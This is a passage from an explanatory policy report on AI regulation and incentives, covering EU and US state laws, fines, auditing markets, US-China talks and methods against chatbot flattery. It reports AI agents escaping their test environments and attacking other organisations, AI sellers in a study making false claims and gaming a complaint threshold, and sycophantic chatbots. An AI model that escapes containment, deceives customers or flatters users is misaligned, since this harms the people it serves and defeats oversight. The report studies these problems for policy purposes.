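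The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine AI models and order a provider to reduce a risk, as the legal bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. Separate rules for high-risk uses of AI won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU has therefore started with the providers, the reverse of the arrangement that backfires in the model.

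States have passed the main frontier safety laws in the United States. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both place their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
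| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |

California lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then requires the company to follow it, so a company can no longer quietly ignore its published policy. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of care. A developer that promises less has less to comply with, and a more careful one still bears the extra cost alone. The duties that apply equally to all large developers are narrower, such as reporting serious incidents and not retaliating against employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

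Illinois has also passed an audit law for frontier developers. Audits make it harder for developers to break their commitments unnoticed, but they can't strengthen weak ones.

The EU's requirement that companies reduce serious risks comes closer to a common standard, although how close depends largely on how strictly the Commission interprets it. None of these laws limits how fast a company may pursue more capable AI.

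### Are the fines large enough?

For a developer with annual turnover above €500 million, the EU's maximum fine equals about 11 days of revenue. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion. On a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, while California's $1 million fine would equal 26 minutes of revenue.

In the earlier example, a developer gained an extra $220 million by secretly skipping the test. A $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above 37%. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if regulators caught every violation, though fines for several violations can add up.

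The gain from cheating could also be much larger. In Gan's model, a developer that waits alone for a month gives up 2.75% of its expected payoff. If that expected payoff is $1 trillion, waiting costs $27.5 billion, about 46 times the EU's maximum fine. The model may overstate the value of a head start, but a company that believed it was in such a race would treat the fine as a minor expense.

The Commission can also restrict access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which is a stronger power than fining. A developer that earned a fifth of its $20 billion in annual revenue in Europe would lose more than $300 million for every month it couldn't sell there. The loss would continue until the company complied, whereas a fine has a ceiling.

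### Can regulators see violations?

The EU sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had broken out of their tests and attacked other organisations, and in November it sent both companies further questions.

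Virkkunen said the Commission had further questions because it still didn't know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe, even though the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. It had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. When that happens, even an honest company can't report everything.

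In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the month. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. No developer had therefore paid a fine over these incidents, and it is too early to know whether the threat of a fine changes behaviour.

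The EU law may not apply. Some legal experts argue that it covers only models already on the market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model escapes and affects the European market. On that reading, a developer with poorly isolated tests breaks no rule until that happens. California's law goes further here by also requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

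The Commission can at least fine a provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the main rules, according to the unofficial copy of the law in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. But enforcement also takes staff to read the answers and examine the models. The EU's new enforcement team had 38 people when it started work, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Governments could also license private firms to do some of the checking.

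### Which lies and flattery does the law reach?

Laws on truthfulness are much patchier. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decision, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service was as good as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

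Rules against false advertising help with the market for lemons in advice, because a developer that doesn't check its legal assistant's answers can't advertise that it does. However, it can still sell an assistant that sounds confident, and customers may wrongly infer that the answers have been checked.

The EU bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. The ban could plausibly cover a companion app that manipulated a vulnerable user into giving up medical treatment, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that keeps a user talking for an extra minute and a half after she says goodbye.

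California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if users could reasonably think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted tactics that encourage excessive use, but lawmakers removed this restriction.

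China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It would have banned companies from designing services to be addictive or to replace human contact, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours. The draft addressed the commercial problem more directly because it covered what companies are trying to achieve as well as what chatbots tell people in a crisis.

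Several ordinary kinds of flattery and falsehood remain outside all of these laws in most cases:

- A chatbot tells an adult that her weak business plan is brilliant.
- It takes her side in a quarrel, and her sister never gets an apology.
- It gives her a false answer about history or politics that has nothing to do with a purchase, and she repeats it to her friends.

A general legal duty to tell the truth would cover more of these cases, but somebody would have to decide what is true. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require companies to improve accuracy and to uphold "core socialist values", which shows how easily a government could use such a duty for censorship. In the United States, constitutional protection for speech would be another obstacle.

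Governments could require all large developers to measure sycophancy with the same test and publish the results, or even set a maximum. A company that reduces flattery on its own risks losing customers to a more agreeable chatbot, but a common maximum would lower that risk because its competitors would have to comply too. The test could check whether a chatbot changes its answer when the user disagrees, so a regulator wouldn't have to decide every disputed question. Developers might train their models to pass the test but flatter users just as much elsewhere, so the test would have to change often.

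### Do safety rules protect large companies from competition?

Complying with a law often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. The EU's 2018 privacy law gives some evidence that this can hurt competition. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after it took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and were more likely to drop small ones, which increased concentration among suppliers by 17%. But the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, and the law applied to businesses of every size.

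The American frontier laws avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies. For a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, the $10 million audit from the earlier example would cost only 2% of annual revenue. A bill in Utah used the same threshold for its heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would also vary its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

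Exempting companies with low revenue also creates a risk, because a well-funded company could train a very powerful model before it had sold anything and still avoid the main duties. This gap could matter a lot if the least careful developer determines the danger, as in Polborn's model. A threshold based on computing power is better for catastrophic risks, since a company that can afford a training run above the threshold can probably afford to test the result.

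Industry groups also complain about following different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that this burdens small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is plausible for laws that cover ordinary businesses, but it has little bearing on laws that apply only to the largest developers.

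His association estimates that replacing state laws with one federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the association assumes. The estimate rests on the association's assumptions and doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance.

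### One federal law or many state laws?

A state law can work as a common rule for much of the industry, because few frontier developers would give up their customers in California. Congress could override state laws, which is called federal pre-emption. If it replaced them with equally strong national duties, every developer would face the same rules, but if it put little in their place, careful developers would again be at a disadvantage.

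So far Congress has not overridden the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that privacy campaigners dispute the administration's power to override state law without Congress.

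Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026 while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Utah's frontier safety bill passed a House committee without opposition, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

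The FRONTIER Act would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its Democratic sponsors, now proposes that it override only weaker state laws. The Democrats' victory in the November elections gives her version a better chance. But her Republican co-author hadn't accepted the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could also still veto the bill.

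The original bill would have left states free to regulate businesses that use AI. If its duties for developers had proved weak, states could have strengthened only the rules for those businesses. In Laufer and colleagues' model, weak standards for such businesses can backfire. Trahan's version reduces this danger by also letting states require more from developers.

### What if another country doesn't follow?

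A national rule can't remove the penalty for being careful if a foreign developer wins the same customers by ignoring it. This is a serious objection to a limit on speed. If American developers spent an extra year on their next models and Chinese ones didn't, China could well gain or extend a lead.

The argument that regulation could let another country take the lead is much weaker against existing laws. Even a $10 million audit would be a trivial expense for a leading developer. Publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents also take little time away from research, so these requirements are unlikely to decide which country leads.

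The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers its models there, wherever it is based, so within the EU a European developer doesn't face stricter rules than its American or Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, which suggests that they consider access to Europe worth the effort. The duties don't apply to a foreign developer that sells nothing in the EU, or to an army building systems for its own use. Enforcement can also lead to political disputes. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

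The American government's export decisions suggest that safety rules aren't the main influence on the country's lead over China. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of H200 chips to China. But if delivered, that many chips would probably help Chinese developers far more than an audit requirement would hurt American ones.

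Stricter rules, especially limits on speed, would need an agreement between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

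Neither the exchange nor the channel obliges anyone to slow down or take more care, but they could make a later agreement easier. If the race is a stag hunt, shared testing methods could give each country some of the reassurance it needs, because they would help inspectors compare the two countries' models. Warnings about accidents might also persuade an optimistic government that the danger is real. But a government could report every accident and still race in secret, so a limit on speed would also need a way to check what each country's developers are training.

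## Can markets and public money be designed to reward safety and honesty?

Few governments have enough experts to inspect frontier models themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that private firms compete to do the inspecting. Hadfield and Clark argue that lawmakers can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough. But if industry writes the standards, private companies decide questions that voters should, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation. Clark works for Anthropic, which the proposal would regulate.

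### Private regulators with a government licence

A regulatory market would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on how many fraudulent payments a bank's AI system approves.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every company that the rules cover has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
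4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators, which can keep their licences only if they achieve the outcome.

Competition gives private regulators a reason to invent better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions. In the original proposal, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the regulators compete on cost but not on quality, because all of them have to meet the government's target.

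Regulators that compete for clients may do so by being lenient. Suppose a strict regulator would make a developer spend $50 million on isolating its test environments, and a lenient one wouldn't. If both charge the same fee, the developer saves $50 million by choosing the lenient one. The strict regulator then has to relax its requirements or lose clients.

The threat of losing its licence can deter a regulator from being lenient if the government is likely to notice. If leniency earns the regulator an extra $6 million and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits, the threat works when the chance of losing the licence is above 15%.

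When harms are frequent, the government can identify a lenient regulator by its results. If its clients approve twice as many fraudulent payments as other regulators' clients, a year of data will probably show it. Suppose instead that the harm is a catastrophe, and careful oversight would reduce its yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%. A lenient regulator's clients would still have no catastrophe in 99 years out of 100, so its record would usually look as good as a careful one's. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it lacked in the first place.

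How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model these markets, with the government setting the regulators' incentives. If the government paid regulators only for catching violations, a regulator whose clients all behaved well would earn nothing and have little reason to stay vigilant. A regular payment that the regulator loses if it misses a serious violation avoids this problem. *Both eyes open* also raises the question of whether AI companies would buy the new regulators.

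Another safeguard is to stop developers from choosing their auditors, so that auditors can't win clients by being lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence for this idea. In 2013 Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. But the American proposal makes the industry fees optional, so a developer that fears a strict auditor might stay out.

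### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that create part of such a market. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to audit the controls that companies need to comply with state AI laws.

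Auditors can take money from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must plan how it will suspend organisations for conflicts of interest or false statements. Registered auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

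The main gap is that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. California also hasn't set an outcome that audited developers must achieve. An audit does give a developer some benefit in a lawsuit, since it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Under an early version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. Lawmakers removed the presumption, which weakened both incentives.

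The rule on payment doesn't fully protect an auditor's independence either. An auditor that charges a fixed $5 million a year could lose $20 million over the next four years if it angers its client. Its staff might also hope for jobs with the client. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law restricts them only during the audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

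OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared separate Californian standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state's own costs are modest. The agency estimated that running the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

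Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by May 2027 instead of January 2028. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside frontier developers and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. Making either measure compulsory would bring California much closer to what Hadfield and Clark propose.

### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

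Auditors can check a company's procedures, but they can't check every claim its AI agents make. Online marketplaces have this problem when sellers use agents to write product listings. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty that marketplaces can impose without knowing which claims are true.

The platform sees only how many customers complain. If a seller misleads a share H of its customers, the share who complain is about

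D = d × H + f × (1 − H)

Here d is the chance that a misled customer complains, and f is the chance that a satisfied one complains by mistake. The platform then lowers the seller's rating, r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)

if D is above τ, and otherwise by nothing. The platform chooses the three other values:

- τ is the level of complaints it forgives. It estimates f from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that they are nearly honest, and adds a margin. Yang and colleagues arrive at 7.5%.
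- λ makes the penalty larger for highly rated sellers, because customers trust them more and are less likely to notice a lie. Yang and colleagues use 3.6, but this rests on an assumption about customers that the platform can't check.
- c sets how severe the penalties are overall.

Suppose 5% of satisfied customers and 30% of misled ones complain. An honest seller gets complaints from 5% of its customers and is not penalized. A seller that misleads 40% of its customers gets complaints from 15%, which is 7.5 percentage points too many. If c is 1 and the seller has four stars out of five, its rating falls by 0.29, or about one and a half stars.

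Yang and colleagues tested the design in simulated markets where 30 AI sellers offered products from real catalogues. When the models had been told to be honest but were also under pressure to win sales, between 43% and 93% of the features they added to their listings were false, depending on the model and the wording of the instruction. With the new penalty, honest sellers kept all of their sales, compared with 89% to 96% under other penalties. The new penalty also gave the best combined result for customers and honest sellers with all four models.

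However, the penalty alone barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. It protected customers mainly by moving sales away from sellers with low ratings. The sellers became more honest only when the researchers also gave them a note after their rating fell, which told them to reconsider whatever might have caused the fall but didn't mention honesty. When sellers kept the lesson for later rounds, the rate of false claims was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than without a penalty for the two models that lied most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the others. A general note given at the same moments had almost no effect.

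This suggests that a financial penalty may not influence an AI agent unless its owner sets it up to learn from lost sales. An owner who is losing money has a reason to do that, but the platform can't be sure every owner will.

A seller could also lie just enough to stay below the threshold. In the example, it could mislead 10% of its customers without a penalty. AI sellers that tried this in the experiment misjudged how much they could lie and lost their ratings, but a seller that calculated more accurately might succeed.

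Highly rated sellers may have even more room to cheat. A λ of 3.6 implies that misled customers of the lowest-rated seller are 4.6 times as likely to complain as those of a top-rated seller. If 50% of the former and 11% of the latter complained, a top-rated seller could mislead about 42% of its customers before complaints reached 7.5%. The larger penalty for top-rated sellers wouldn't help, because it multiplies only the complaints above that level, and there would be none.

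The design also depends on customers discovering the lie, so it works poorly for credence goods such as organic vegetables. It would do little about flattery, which users may enjoy and never complain about.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, scores answers without relying on complaints or a known correct answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

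Suppose 100 people answer the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" Sixty say yes and predict that 80% of people will agree. The other forty know that the capital is Canberra, but they also know that this is a common mistake, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People also lose points for inaccurate predictions.

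| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted share | 76% | 24% |
| Score for the answer | −0.234 | +0.531 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.105 | −0.023 |
| Total | −0.339 | +0.508 |

The correct answer wins even though most people got it wrong, and whoever calculates the scores doesn't need to know the capital of Australia.

People on both sides can expect to do best by answering honestly. Someone who believes the answer is yes expects 80% to agree with her, but she expects the average prediction to be lower because people who disagree with her will predict fewer yeses. She therefore expects "yes" to be surprisingly common. Someone who believes the answer is no can reason the same way about "no".

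Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used these scores to train chatbots. They gave a model a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it, and collected 64 responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They then trained the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely.

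They prove that honest answers earn more on average than flattering ones in a large enough group, under these main assumptions:

- The 64 responses behave like people who share the same background beliefs but have each seen different evidence, and who try to maximise their scores.
- Each response's honest view gives some information about what the others will conclude.
- The model repeats the user's opinion at a fixed rate, whatever it believes, and flattery affects only its answers.
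- The predictions are accurate, so they already allow for this flattery.

Under these assumptions, frequent agreement with the user is expected, so it earns no bonus. Before the predictions become accurate, flattery can earn a higher reward than honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues also prove only that honest answers get a higher reward, not that the training itself will reduce flattery.

In the main experiment, training reduced the share of test questions on which the user's opinion changed the model's answer from 23% to 4%. After training, the model answered 93% of questions correctly when it saw the user's opinion, up from 80%.

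The results were less consistent with other models. Flattery on this test fell clearly for two of the five models and changed little for the other three, though one of those had less flattery to begin with. When the researchers rewarded only the answers and not the predictions, the main model started giving the same answer to everything. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full score, which the theory can't explain, because that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method can work than that the theory correctly explains why.

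Training on examples with known correct answers reduced flattery slightly more than the Bayesian Truth Serum did, with about one eightieth of the computation. The Bayesian Truth Serum is most useful when nobody has a reliable set of answers. But it rewards a model for reporting its beliefs, which may be wrong. The experiments used only questions with two possible answers, so they don't show whether the method would stop a chatbot from praising a bad business plan.

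Most importantly, a developer has to want a less flattering model. The method makes honesty possible without an answer key, but it doesn't change how much money developers make from flattery.

### Grants, institutes, prizes and purchases

When private companies won't supply enough of a public good, the standard remedy is for the government to pay for it. Britain has tried this. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI, and in July 2025 the government and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million for research grants. Both sums are tiny compared with the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify for the United States.

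The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI systems for the federal government, but it works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). A public institute also depends on political support. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, repeats reports that officials ordered the center's staff to stop work for much of a recent period of alarm about powerful models.

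Governments can also give researchers access to computing power. Hatheway writes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics rely on partnerships with these companies, which influences what the academics study. Public computing power would let researchers investigate questions that a company would prefer to avoid.

Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for success. For example, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up the development of tools that would let rivals check whether each is keeping an agreement. Suppose it costs $30 million to try to build such a tool, and the chance of success is 20%. A company will try for a prize only if

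20% × prize > $30 million

so the prize has to be more than $150 million. If the attempt fails, the company bears the loss and the government pays nothing.

The government could commit to buying 1,000 inspection devices at $200,000 each if they pass a test. In 2009, donors used a similar method when they committed $1.5 billion to support purchases of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. A purchase commitment works well when the government needs many copies of a product, while a prize suits a discovery that everyone can use once somebody publishes it.

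Both require a clear definition of success before the work begins. Nobody can yet define success that precisely for research into why models deceive people, so grants suit it better. But grants pay researchers whether or not they find anything useful.

### Does public money add to what companies spend?

Public money may replace some of what companies would have spent anyway. In the first worked example, a developer that kept a quarter of the benefit from safety spent $25 million, while the best amount for society was $400 million. If the government spends $10 million on the same work, the developer can cut its spending to $15 million, leaving the total unchanged. If the government spends $300 million, the developer spends nothing and the total is $300 million.

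A matching grant works better because it lowers the cost of each extra dollar the developer spends. If the government pays 75 cents of every dollar, the developer keeps spending until

5/√s = 0.25

which gives a total of $400 million. The government pays $300 million of this, as before, but the developer now pays $100 million instead of nothing. Like the subsidies in Tsoy's model, the grant increases safety without reducing the developer's profits.

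But with a 75% subsidy, a developer could gain a lot by relabelling ordinary research as safety work. The government could avoid both problems by funding work that developers wouldn't do at all, such as tools for checking on rivals or studies that might embarrass the industry. Even then, part of the money might only raise salaries if there aren't enough qualified researchers. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs already go straight into the private sector.

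There is little direct evidence on how much public funding replaces AI companies' own safety spending. In other industries, economists have found that public research money sometimes replaced private spending and sometimes encouraged more of it.

### What each design has to measure

| Design | What somebody has to measure | Who pays | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Whether developers achieve the required outcome | Developers | Choose a lenient regulator |
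| California's audits | Whether a developer's controls comply with state law | Developers that choose an audit | Hire an auditor that wants repeat business |
| Reputation penalty | Customer complaints | Dishonest sellers, through lost sales | Tell lies that few customers discover |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | How answers compare with predictions | The developer, through computing costs | Use it only on the kinds of question that outsiders test |
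| Matching grants | How much a developer spends on safety | Taxpayers and developers | Relabel ordinary research as safety work |
| Prizes and purchase commitments | Whether a product passes a test | Taxpayers, if it succeeds | Build something that passes the test but fails in practice |

Better safety tests would improve several of these designs, and the tests are themselves a public good. A reliable test for whether a model hides its intentions would help private regulators, insurers and courts, but each would prefer that someone else pay for it. Developers have little reason to fund a test that might stop them from selling their models, so public funding for it would probably displace less private spending than public funding for reliability research would.

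To stop developers from training their models to pass such a test, a government institute could keep some of the questions secret and run the test for all developers. This would work only if developers were required to give the institute access to their models.
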